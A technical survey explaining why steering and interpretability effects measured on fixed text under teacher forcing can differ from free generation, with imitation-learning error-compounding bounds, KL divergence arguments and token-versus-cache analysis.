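# Interpretability and steering results that hold on fixed text but fail when a language model generates freely

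## What fixed-text tests and free-generation tests measure

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Interpretability researchers study the internal states that lead to each token, and they often alter those states to see what changes in the output, such as the tone of an answer or a fact it contains. They measure the change mainly by running the altered model over existing text and recording its predictions, or by letting it generate its own text. The results can disagree because, in free generation, each token the altered model produces becomes part of the input for the next one.

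In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) added a vector to the internal state of Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta, to make its answers short-sighted. The prompt offered a new car now or a better one after a year, and ended mid-reply with "As a farsighted individual, I would prefer the". Without the vector, "immediate" was not among the ten most probable next tokens. With the vector, it had a probability of 0.39, and "shorter" and "short" had another 0.16 between them, so the vector appears to work at that position. But the model's generated text began with "latter", which also had a probability of 0.39, and ended up in favour of waiting a year. Pres and colleagues warn that a single generated answer can hide a real change in the probabilities, since another random draw might have started with "immediate". Probabilities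 at one position can also be a poor guide to the generated text. In this example, the probability of a wanted token rose sharply, but the model generated "latter" and the rest of the sentence agreed with it.

### How a model predicts and generates

Given a sequence of tokens, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. This is next-token prediction. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the single steps, as Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, write it:

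$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the response tokens before position $t$. Together with the prompt, they form the prefix for that position. The formula holds whether a person, another model or the model itself wrote the prefix.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a stack of layers. At each token position a transformer carries a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write the work of layer $\ell$ at position $i$ as two additions:

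$$\tilde{h}_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)}\big(h_{1:i}^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad h_i^{(\ell+1)} = \tilde{h}_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(\ell)}\big(\tilde{h}_i^{(\ell)}\big)$$

The attention term brings in information from position $i$ and all earlier positions. The MLP term, a small feed-forward network, works on position $i$ alone. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into next-token probabilities.

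In attention, the current position computes a query, and every position up to and including it has a key and a value. The match between the query and each key determines how much of the corresponding value the current position takes in. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. *Cache Engineering for Agents* (2026) explains that the next prediction then depends on the current token and the cached states of the tokens before it. An alteration made during generation can therefore affect later predictions through both the cached keys and values and the tokens that the model has written.

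Teacher forcing means running a model over given text, so that each prediction depends on the supplied tokens rather than on tokens the model generated. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to join a question to a fixed answer, feed in the whole string, and collect the predictions for all the answer tokens in a single pass. The third prediction depends on the supplied second token even if the model would have chosen a different one. The term comes from the training of recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sequence step by step. *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) traces it to *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks* (Williams and Zipser, 1989).

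A rollout is text that the model generates token by token, with each token becoming input for the next. For an agent, a model that acts through tools, the rollout is the full sequence of actions and observations. In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) named the mismatch "exposure bias" that arises when a model is trained only on real text but must continue from its own output when used.

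Text is on-policy for a model if the model would produce it in the given context, and off-policy if it would not. Altering the model can change which text is on-policy. For example, an answer that the original model wrote may be off-policy for the same model after a researcher adds a vector to its activations.

### What researchers alter or read

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations, the internal values it computes for a given input, to change its behaviour. In the simplest case, the residual stream $h$ becomes $h + \alpha r$, where $r$ is the direction and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. Researchers often compute $r$ by averaging the activations over examples that show the behaviour and subtracting the average over examples that do not. Full steering applies the vector at every generated token.

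Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another to measure how much of the difference in output that activation accounts for. Causal tracing, which Liu and colleagues describe as the usual way to find the token and layer that matter most for a fact, is a similar method. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property, such as the tense of a verb, from a model's activations. It alters nothing in the model, but its accuracy also depends on the text that produced the activations. A knowledge edit changes a small subset of the model's weights to alter one fact in its output, such as the name of a person's employer.

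### Three test regimes

Suppose that $f(c)$ is some quantity that one can compute from the altered model's prediction after any context $c$, meaning the prompt and whatever response tokens follow it. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) works with a typical one, the increase in the probability of a token $z$ under steering of strength $\alpha$:

$$\Delta p(z \mid c, \alpha) = p_\alpha(z \mid c) - p_0(z \mid c)$$

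A test reports an average of $f$ over many contexts. What separates the three regimes is where those contexts come from.

In fixed-text scoring, researchers measure predictions under teacher forcing and generate nothing. With prompts $x$ and responses $y$ from a dataset $D$, the average is

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} f(x, y_{<t})\right]$$

In continuation from a fixed prefix, researchers supply the first $k$ tokens of a response and the altered model, $\tilde{p}$, generates the rest, $z$:

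$$C_k = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim \tilde{p}(\cdot\mid x,\,y_{\le k})}\left[\frac{1}{|z|}\sum_{t=1}^{|z|} f(x, y_{\le k}, z_{<t})\right]$$

In full rollout the altered model generates from the first response token, with the intervention in place throughout:

$$R = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim \tilde{p}(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|z|}\sum_{t=1}^{|z|} f(x, z_{<t})\right]$$

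Setting $k = 0$ turns the second formula into the third, but continuation from a fixed prefix can give very different results from full rollout, because the altered model might never have produced the supplied tokens itself. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) reports one steering vector that raised accuracy from 26.6% to 66.0% when the model continued fixed prefixes but lowered it from 67.6% to 25.6% in full rollout.

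Multiple-choice tests are often a special case of fixed-text scoring, in which the researcher reads off the probability of a single answer letter. Pres and colleagues compared this format with open-ended answers for a steering vector meant to make a model corrigible (willing to accept changes to itself). The steered model answered (A) when it was asked to authorise a more formal tone and given the options (A) "yes" and (B) "no". Without the options, it replied to the same question that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation. The comparison does not isolate the effect of generation, because the prompts also differ, but it does show how much a supplied format can contribute to a good score.

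Fixed-text scoring can use text generated by the altered model, as well as text from people or the unaltered model. *VERS* (2026), a study of steering in reasoning models, took 789 answers that a steered model had already generated and ran each through the model twice, once with steering and once without. Because the tokens are identical in both runs, any difference at a position where steering is not applied must come through the cache. This design does not measure the effects steering has by changing the tokens.

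One has to choose $f$ carefully for it to mean the same thing in all three regimes. The probability of the dataset's next token, an obvious choice, makes sense only while the prefix matches the dataset. Ranzato and colleagues point out this problem in a training method that mixes real and generated words. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has produced "I took a walk", the next reference word is "walk" again.

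Many generation tests score the finished text, by checking a final answer or asking a second model to judge it, instead of averaging a per-token quantity. A comparison with a fixed-text score may therefore involve different measures as well as different prefixes. Some faults also have no real counterpart on supplied text. Repetition by the model, for example, can't appear when the test uses a dataset of human sentences. In *Right Token, Right Time* (2026), full steering to reduce toxicity in Llama 3.1 8B raised a measure of repeated three-token sequences from 0.01 to 0.12. Perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is, rose from 23.0 to 48.6.

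### A four-token example

In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to repeat the sentence "It is snowing." and added a vector for the past tense. When they added it only at the generated token before the verb, the output was "It was snowing." When they added it at every generation step, the output was "It was a day", which is also in the past tense but no longer mentions snow.

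The following example uses invented numbers to show how such a result can pass a fixed-text test. Let the wanted text be "It was snowing", split into the four tokens "It", "was", "snow" and "ing", and let $f$ be the probability that the steered model assigns to the next token of that sentence. Without steering, "was" has a probability of 0.1. The model always takes the most probable token, as in the experiment.

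| Steered model | It | was | snow | ing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-text scoring | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| Continuation after "It was snow" | – | – | – | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Continuation after "It was" | – | – | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.20 |
| Full rollout | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.53 |

At the third position, steering has raised the probability of "a" to 0.5 and left "snow" at 0.4. Under teacher forcing, this does slight harm at that position and none afterwards, because the prefix still contains "snow" and "ing" follows it easily. In full rollout, "a" is added to the text, and no fourth token can then complete the sentence. The first three predictions are identical in the two tests, so the whole difference in the averages comes from replacing "snow" with "a". In a longer text, every later position would have that token in its prefix, and small errors can compound.

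The two middle rows differ only in where the supplied text stops. The steered model looks better than in any other row when the text runs past the weak point, but worse than in full rollout when the text stops one token earlier. A result from fixed prefixes is therefore hard to interpret without knowing where the researchers cut the text.

### The gap can run either way

Supplied tokens can also weaken an effect. Suppose the same past-tense vector is tested on the supplied sentence "She sings and dances", with each word a single token. At the second position, the steered model gives "sang" a probability of 0.6. Teacher forcing still keeps "sings" in the prefix, and that present-tense cue is strong, so the probability of "danced" after "She sings and" is only 0.3. In full rollout the model has written "sang", and the probability of "danced" after "She sang and" is 0.9. Averaged over the two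 verbs, the probability of the past tense is 0.45 on fixed text and 0.75 in free generation. These numbers are invented too, but it is ordinary for supplied text to contradict a change that generated text would support.

Scores can be lower or higher in free generation than on fixed text. When Jung and colleagues scored the same knowledge edits under teacher forcing and in free generation, one editing method's success rate fell from 0.912 to 0.604, while another method's score for leaving unrelated answers unchanged rose from 0.571 to 0.714.

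Fixed-text scores can be both too generous and too harsh within one dataset, even without an intervention. Liu and colleagues asked an unedited Llama 3 8B model 2,000 factual questions, and a second model judged that about a third of its free answers agreed with the dataset. They then scored the model under teacher forcing, counting how many tokens of the reference answer ranked first at their positions. This counted 37.6% of tokens as correct on questions the model had answered wrongly and only 40.6% on those it had answered correctly, so the score barely separated facts the model could state from those it could not. Wrong answers probably scored so well because part of a reference answer can make the rest predictable. For example, after "Massachusetts", the words "Institute of Technology" are probable whatever the question was. Correct answers scored poorly because a model that would write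 "MIT" gets no credit when the reference answer is the full name.

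## How small per-token errors can compound

Behaviour cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert. The program is trained to predict the expert's recorded actions and then acts on its own. A program that learned to drive this way may drift a little towards the edge of the road, where the recordings are no guide because the expert never drove there. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) treats next-token training as a special case of behaviour cloning. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the expert is whoever or whatever produced the training text. Testing the learner on the expert's states is then teacher forcing, so imitation learning theory shows how much such a test can establish about a rollout.

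### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage from small errors can grow with the square of the horizon, the number of steps in a rollout. Suppose that the expert always takes the same action in the same state, and that the learner chooses a different action in a share $e$ of the states that the expert visits. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and $J$ is the expected total cost over $T$ steps. Then

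$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + eT^2$$

To see where the square comes from, let the learner and the expert start in the same state and meet the same chance events. They visit the same states until the learner first chooses a different action. Write $e_s$ for the learner's error rate on the expert's states at step $s$, so that the average of these rates is $e$. The chance that the two have separated by step $t$ is at most $e_1 + \dots + e_t$. After that, the error rate on the expert's states no longer tells us anything about the learner, and each step may cost up to 1 more than the expert's. Over all steps, the extra cost is at most

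$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{s=1}^{t} e_s \;\le\; T\sum_{s=1}^{T} e_s \;=\; eT^2$$

One factor of $T$ counts the opportunities for a first error, and the other counts the steps that a first error can spoil.

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a more exact count for a constant error rate. The first error falls on step $t$ with probability $e(1-e)^{t-1}$. If the learner never gets back on course, that error spoils the remaining $T-t+1$ steps, so the expected number of bad steps is

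$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} e(1-e)^{t-1}(T-t+1)$$

With an error rate of 0.001 per step over 1,000 steps, a model makes about one error on average under teacher forcing, because the supplied text returns it to the expert's path after every mistake. When the model generates freely, it takes about 368 bad steps on average if it never recovers from its first error, and about 10 if it recovers ten steps after each error.

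| Steps | Errors under teacher forcing | Bad steps if the first error is never undone | Bad steps if each error lasts ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 9,001 | 100 |

The third column grows almost quadratically only when the whole run is unlikely to contain an error. In a 10,000-step run, the learner almost always goes wrong early, so nearly every step is bad.

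Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point to a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen in which quadratic growth really occurs. The predictor errs with probability $e$ when its input is the correct previous output. When its input is its own previous output, it makes an expected

$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2e)^{T+1}}{4e} + \frac{1}{2}$$

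mistakes. The same count results from a sequence of two symbols in which every mistake flips all later outputs, until another mistake happens to flip them back. For an error rate of 0.001 and 1,000 steps, that is about 284 mistakes, against one under teacher forcing.

Ross and colleagues also proved a bound that is linear in the horizon, $ueT$ instead of $eT^2$. Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. It is small when the expert can repair any mistake within a few steps, and the last column of the table sets it to 10. But $e$ is now the error rate on the states that the learner itself visits, which we can't measure from the expert's recordings. DAgger, the training method they introduced in the same work, therefore collects the expert's choice of action in those states.

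### Does the chance of a correct answer fall exponentially?

A popular argument turns similar arithmetic into a verdict on language models. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, let $e$ be the probability that any one token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is then

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

The slide called language models of this type "doomed" and the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes another version of the slide, which adds "assuming independence of errors". Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists two further assumptions, that the error rate is the same at every position and that no error can be undone. If all three assumptions hold, the chance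 of a correct answer halves about every 70 tokens at a per-token error rate of 1%, and about every 700 tokens at 0.1%. At 0.1%, it falls to 0.37 after 1,000 tokens.

Let $e_t$ be the probability that the text leaves the set of correct answers at step $t$, given that it has not left before. The probability that it never leaves is the product of the terms $(1-e_t)$, even if the steps depend strongly on one another. The argument that small errors compound therefore depends mainly on how $e_t$ changes along the text and on whether a text that contains a mistake has left the set permanently.

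The error rate could fall or rise with length. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, divide tokens into a few key ones, such as factual claims and logical operators, and a majority that syntax and the text so far make easy to predict. With $k$ key tokens, their formula is

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^{k}\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

Arbuzov and colleagues argue that the error rate on non-key tokens, $e_{\text{non}}$, goes to zero as context accumulates, and that the number of key tokens, $k$, grows more slowly than the total number of tokens, $n$, or stops growing. If a 1,000-token answer had 20 key tokens with a 1% error rate and no errors elsewhere, it would be correct with probability 0.82. With a 1% error rate on every token, that probability would be about 0.00004. The slower growth of $k$ is a hypothesis. In the measurement they rely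 on, about 9% of tokens in natural text depended on distant context. If that share stayed the same at every length, $k$ would be proportional to $n$, and the probability of a correct answer would still decay exponentially, only more slowly. They call their model "a synthesis, not a derivation" and note that no benchmark has yet measured its three quantities together.

A constant error rate may also be too optimistic. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes a model in which earlier errors stay in the context and make later ones more likely. The error rate at step $t$ is roughly $\bar q(1+c)^{t-1}$, where $\bar q$ is the error rate with no earlier errors in the context and $c$ measures the effect of earlier errors. With $\bar q = 0.001$ and $c = 0.005$, the error rate rises from 0.1% at the first step to 1.2% by step 500. These values are illustrative,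 because the paper's model is qualitative and has no fitted parameters.

Whether the model can recover from errors makes the largest difference. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error. *Planning with Transformers* (2026) allows a wrong state to become correct again with a probability of at most $c$ per step, and Miranda proposes a similar two-state model as the alternative to $(1-e)^n$. If the recovery probability is exactly $c$, the share of wrong steps settles at $e/(e+c)$. With $e = 0.001$ and $c = 0.1$, about 1% of steps are wrong at any length, which agrees with the 10 bad steps in 1,000 above. After 1,000 steps, the text still has only a 0.37 chance of containing no errors, but it has a 0.99 chance of being in a correct state.

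Which of these two numbers matters depends on the task. A computer-checked proof fails if it has a wrong line, unless the checker lets the model go back and replace it, while a worked answer can include a mistake and still succeed if the model corrects it. One commenter on *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* used this point against the formula, arguing that a model that reasons in writing can make a wrong estimate, revise it and finish with the right answer, so the chance of error does not only go up. How far the formula is off for a given model depends on its measured rate of self-correction. The formula $(1-e)^n$ does not hold for long outputs in general, but it is correct for tasks where a single wrong token makes the whole output fail and the error rate is steady.

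Another commenter restated the argument without counting errors, claiming that as text sampled from a model gets longer, it becomes exponentially less probable under the distribution of human text than typical human text of the same length. The post's author replied that improbable text need not be wrong, since people want an answer that makes sense, not one that a particular person would have written. The exponential fall is also not guaranteed. If human text at each step has one token with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, a model that always writes the more probable token produces text more probable than typical human text. Comparing the probabilities that two models give to whole texts still seems a better way to pose the problem than marking tokens right or wrong.

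### The chain rule for KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a distribution $Q$ is from a distribution $P$:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{y} P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The KL divergence of $P$ from $Q$ is zero if the two distributions are identical and large if $Q$ gives low probability to outcomes that $P$ often produces. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes the value.

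For a language model, the probability of a response is a product over tokens, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum over tokens. Averaging that sum over responses from $P$ gives the chain rule:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D\big(P(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,Q(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

The divergence between two models' whole responses equals the sum of the per-token divergences, provided the prefixes come from $P$, the first of the two models. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) takes this rule from the standard textbook by Cover and Thomas, and *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) states it for language models.

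Let $P$ be the base model and $Q$ the steered model. A researcher can sample responses from $P$, run both models over them under teacher forcing, and add up the per-token divergences. The average total estimates the divergence between base and steered rollouts, even though $Q$ has not generated any text. This fixed-text score therefore constrains how far the steered model's rollouts can differ from the base model's.

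The same calculation on human text gives no such guarantee. Suppose that the base model opens nine answers in ten with "Certainly", that no human response in the dataset does, and that steering changes only what follows this word. The divergence on human text is then zero, while most rollouts may be completely different. In *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, Zucchet and Linderman (2026) separate the source of the prefixes from the direction of the divergence when training a student model to match a teacher's predictions (distillation). Any combination of the two gives a usable training objective. But for a divergence between whole sequences, the prefixes must come from whichever model is listed first in the divergence.

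Total variation translates nats into behaviour. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any one property of the response, such as whether it mentions snow. Pinsker's inequality bounds it from the KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D(P\,\|\,Q)}$$

Suppose the divergence on the base model's own samples averages 0.001 nats per token. Over 20 tokens the total is 0.02 nats, so by Pinsker's bound the total variation is at most 0.1, and no property of a 20-token response can differ in frequency by more than 10 percentage points between the two models. Over 200 tokens the limit is 32 points. Over 2,000 tokens the total is 2 nats and the bound is 1, which rules nothing out because total variation never exceeds 1. The long rollouts may still be very similar, but the per-token average isn't enough to establish that.

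A small average divergence per token can also hide a large change in behaviour. If steering raises the share of responses with some property from 5% to 60%, the total variation distance is at least 0.55, so by Pinsker's inequality the KL divergence is at least 0.6 nats per response. Over 200 tokens, that averages only 0.003 nats per token, and the whole change may happen at one early token. The bound is therefore most useful for testing claims that steering has no side effects. On prompts where the vector should change nothing, a small total divergence over the whole response is evidence for such a claim, though a small per-token average may not be.

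Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, derive a version of the bound for short continuations. It covers any yes-or-no test that looks at a prefix from $P$ and the next $k$ tokens. Averaged over positions in a text of $n$ tokens, the results for $P$'s own continuation and for one by $Q$ differ by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{2n}\,D(P\,\|\,Q)}$$

At 0.001 nats per token, the limit for 20-token continuations is again 0.1, whether the text has 100 tokens or 100,000. This guarantee applies when the steered model continues a fixed prefix that the base model wrote. It does not cover the last 20 tokens of a long steered rollout, because the steered model also wrote everything before them.

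The chain rule applies only if the researcher scores the same model that will generate. The steering vector must act at the same token positions during scoring and generation, and the sampling temperature must be the same. A finite sample can also miss a rare prefix at which the two models differ enormously.

Greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable token, needs a different measure because a tiny change in the probabilities can swap the two most probable tokens, as when "a" overtook "snow" in the previous section's invented example. One can run the steered model over the base model's greedy responses and count the positions where its top token differs from the base model's. The expected count is an upper limit on the probability that the two models' greedy outputs differ, by the same argument as for the quadratic bound.

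### What training can guarantee

The quadratic bound takes the error rate as given. It leaves open whether a better learner could avoid the growth with $T$ when it has to work from a limited number of expert runs. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that without further assumptions no learner can. For every method of learning from $N$ runs in a world of $|S|$ states, there is an environment in which the learner falls short of the expert by at least the order of

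$$\frac{|S|\,T^2}{N}$$

Some states do not appear in the $N$ runs. In those states, the learner has no data on what the expert would do or where each action leads, and in some environments a wrong guess does lasting harm. The term $|S|/N$ corresponds to the error rate $e$.

The lower bound holds even if the learner can question the expert while acting, so in the worst case DAgger has no advantage over behaviour cloning. Knowing in advance where each action leads reduces the shortfall to the order of $|S|T^{3/2}/N$ or less when the expert is deterministic. Ross and Bagnell's example of quadratic growth is weaker evidence for such a lower bound. As Rajaraman and colleagues note, it describes one particular learner with error rate $e$, and behaviour cloning copies the expert perfectly in that example after a single recorded run.

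A bound that counts states has little use for language, where the states are prefixes and almost every long prefix is new. A transformer applies the same weights at every position and has to generalise from the prefixes it has seen. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed learners of this kind, trained with the log loss, which is also the loss of next-token training. Let $J$ now stand for expected total reward, and let $\Pi$ be the set of policies from which the learner chooses. If the expert is deterministic, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

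$$J(\text{expert}) - J(\text{learner}) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}$$

The horizon can still affect the bound through its assumptions, even though it does not appear in the formula. The set $\Pi$ must contain the expert, a condition called realizability. The total reward of a run must lie between 0 and $R$, so if every step can earn a reward of 1, then $R = T$ and the bound grows linearly with $T$. The term $\log|\Pi|$ must not grow with the horizon, which is plausible when the steps share parameters. If each step has a separate policy and its own reward, the bound grows quadratically again.

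Foster and colleagues analyse whole runs instead of single steps. Minimising the log loss means choosing the policy under which the recorded runs are most probable, so the learner's distribution over runs approaches the expert's as $N$ increases. They then use the fact that the chance that the learner's actions ever differ from the expert's is the same along the learner's runs as along the expert's. A bound on errors in the expert's states therefore also applies in the learner's, with no extra factor of $T$.

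A learner that makes 0.001 errors per step still has a 0.63 probability of making at least one error in a 1,000-step run. The theorem shows that training can reduce the chance of any error in the whole run, and that the number of expert runs needed does not increase with their length. The guarantee is weaker when the expert acts at random, as a language model does when it samples tokens. The shortfall then shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{N}$, and when every step earns a reward, some problems require a number of runs that grows as $T^2$, even if the learner can question the expert.

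Foster and colleagues trained copies of neural-network experts, giving each copy the same architecture as its expert so that realizability held. The copy's shortfall did not increase significantly with the length of the run for a simulated walking figure or an Atari game, but it did in a small language task, where a transformer had to close a series of brackets in the right order. The expert's weights also grew with length in this task, a sign that longer sequences call for a more complex policy, and the researchers attribute the growing shortfall to this complexity.

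Realizability is doubtful for real text, since no model can represent the distribution of everything on the internet exactly. Rohatgi and colleagues studied such misspecified models using the squared Hellinger distance, which measures the difference between two distributions. They constructed cases in which the best model in the class is a small squared distance $m$ from the expert's distribution over sequences of $T$ tokens, but next-token training picks a model whose squared distance is at least on the order of $mT$, up to a constant cap. If $m$ is 0.0001 and the sequences have 1,000 tokens, this lower bound is on the order of 0.1. More data does not help in these cases, because the wrong model has a lower expected loss.

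In principle, a different method could do better. A statistical procedure called the $\rho$-estimator stays within a constant factor of the best model at any sequence length $T$, but it has to compare every candidate with every other on whole sequences, which is impractical for large models. Methods that add up a separate loss for each token cannot in general keep the factor below order $T$. The proof of this limit uses models that share no parameters between positions and a misspecification that shrinks exponentially with length, so it is unclear how far the limit applies to transformers. For a simplified class of language models, Rohatgi and colleagues showed that no efficient algorithm can get the factor far below order $T$ unless a standard cryptographic assumption is false.

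*Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) also studies learners that cannot match the expert everywhere, using methods that let the learner act during training. This shows which of the learner's unavoidable errors lead to bad outcomes and which are harmless. The expert's runs alone don't provide this information.

### Which results apply to a steered model

Several of these results hold for any two models, regardless of how the models were made. They include the separation argument behind the quadratic bound, the KL chain rule, Pinsker's inequality, and one step in the proof by Foster and colleagues. That step shows that when the expert is deterministic, the difference in reward is at most $4R$ times the squared Hellinger distance between the two distributions over runs. A researcher can apply all these results by treating the unsteered model as the expert and the steered model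 as the learner, but has to measure the distance between them because the way a steering vector is made does not keep it small.

The guarantees about training do not apply to steering, because they assume a learner that chose, from a set of policies containing the expert, the one that best predicts $N$ expert runs. A typical steering vector is a difference between average activations, multiplied by a strength that a researcher picks for its effect on behaviour. It is not chosen to maximise the probability of any recorded text, so the term $\log|\Pi|/N$ has no counterpart for the steered model. Using more examples makes the average more precise, but does not necessarily bring the steered rollouts closer to a target.

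Cao and Vempala give another guarantee that no longer applies once a model is steered. They prove in their main theorem that training a recurrent network of suitable size to predict the next token produces a model whose next $k$ tokens can't be reliably told from real text by any test of limited size. If such a test existed, one could use it to reweight the model's predictions and lower the loss, so no such test exists when training has reached the minimum loss. Steering moves the model away from that minimum.

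The unsteered model is also the wrong target for the behaviour that steering should change. A researcher who steers towards the past tense wants the steered model to match one that writes in the past tense and is otherwise the same as the unsteered model, but has no such model to sample from. The researcher can use past-tense sentences written by people instead. The quadratic bound then compares the steered model with those people, and $e$ is the rate at which the steered model fails to choose their next word. Even a very good language model often fails at that, so the bound is far too loose to be useful.

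Some researchers train a steering vector by gradient descent to make example responses more probable. This is behaviour cloning in which the set $\Pi$ contains only the models reachable by adding a single vector. Such a small set probably does not contain the target, so the results on misspecified models apply. Those results do not rule out a vector that fits the examples well token by token but produces rollouts that get worse with length.

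The linear bound $ueT$ also applies when comparing a steered model with the unsteered one. If the unsteered model could recover within ten steps of any wrong token in the steered model's rollouts, $u$ would be at most 10. But $e$ is the steered model's error rate in its own rollouts, which a test on the unsteered model's text does not measure. Under full steering, the vector that contributed to a mistake is still applied at the next token, so $e$ may be much higher than the error rate on the unsteered model's text.

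## How steering feeds back through tokens and cached activations

A steering vector added at one position can change every later prediction, both through the tokens the model writes and through cached activations. Scoring on fixed text removes the effect through tokens but sometimes keeps the effect through the cache. How well a fixed-text result predicts free generation therefore depends on which of the two produces the effect.

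### One steering step

Suppose a researcher adds $\alpha r$ to the output of layer $\ell$ at one position while the model generates. The layers up to $\ell$ have already run at that position, so the addition doesn't affect their computations there. Residual connections carry the added vector through the later layers, whose attention and MLP outputs also change because they are computed from the altered residual stream. This changes the next-token probabilities from which the model samples a token.

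In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced this upward path for vectors that make a model refuse or comply with a request. They estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the difference between steered and unsteered predictions. In Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B, about a tenth of the connections recovered 85% of the steering effect. The most important connections led into the MLPs, the attention values and the final conversion to token probabilities, and almost none led into queries or keys. When the researchers froze all attention scores at their unsteered levels, steering performance fell by 8.83%. The refusal vector therefore mainly changes what information a position passes on, and has little effect on which positions the model attends to.

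The layers above $\ell$ also compute the position's cached keys and values from the altered stream. The next position starts from the embedding of the token the model has just written, so if steering changes that token, the change enters at the first layer and can affect every layer. The altered keys and values affect only the layers above $\ell$, because the lower layers' cache is the same as it would be without steering.

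Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, say that the effects of steering spread vertically, through later layers, and horizontally, into future tokens. They argue that repeated additions to the activations can build up into "oversteering". Their own method edits the cached keys and values only once, before generation starts.

### The token channel and the cache channel

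Earlier steering can affect a later prediction through two channels. The token channel is its effect through the tokens the model wrote while steered. The cache channel is its effect through altered keys and values when the tokens stay the same. A vector added at the current position also directly affects the prediction made there.

Write the next-token distribution as

$$p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}, K_{<t}, s_t), \qquad K_{<t} = F(x, y_{<t}, s_{<t})$$

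where $K_{<t}$ is the cache of earlier positions, $s_t$ is the vector added where the model predicts $y_t$, and $s_{<t}$ stands for the vectors added before that. In an unsteered model the tokens determine the cache completely, so there is no need to write it separately. With steering, the same tokens can have different caches. A researcher can compute $F$ for any text and any pattern of steering, including combinations that no rollout would produce.

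A proposition in *KVFocus* (2026), a study of reusing cached documents, shows how a changed cache can act on identical text. Let $\delta^{(\ell)}$ be the size of the difference between two runs in the hidden state at layer $\ell$, and let $E^{(\ell)}$ measure the difference between their caches of earlier tokens. Then

$$\delta^{(\ell+1)} \le \beta^{(\ell)}\,\delta^{(\ell)} + \psi^{(\ell)}\,E^{(\ell)}, \qquad \delta^{(0)} = 0$$

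The constants $\beta$ and $\psi$ bound the layer's sensitivity to the current state and to the cache. The difference starts at zero because the tokens, and so their embeddings, are the same. The difference can enter only through $E$, and later layers may then enlarge it. The formula is an upper bound, so it shows where an effect can come from but not its actual size.

The three test regimes, subdivided by where the researcher applies the vector, let different channels through:

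| Test | Token channel | Cache channel |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-text scoring, vector only at the scored position | closed | closed |
| Fixed-text scoring, vector at every position | closed | open |
| Continuation from a fixed prefix, vector only on generated tokens | open after the prefix | open after the prefix |
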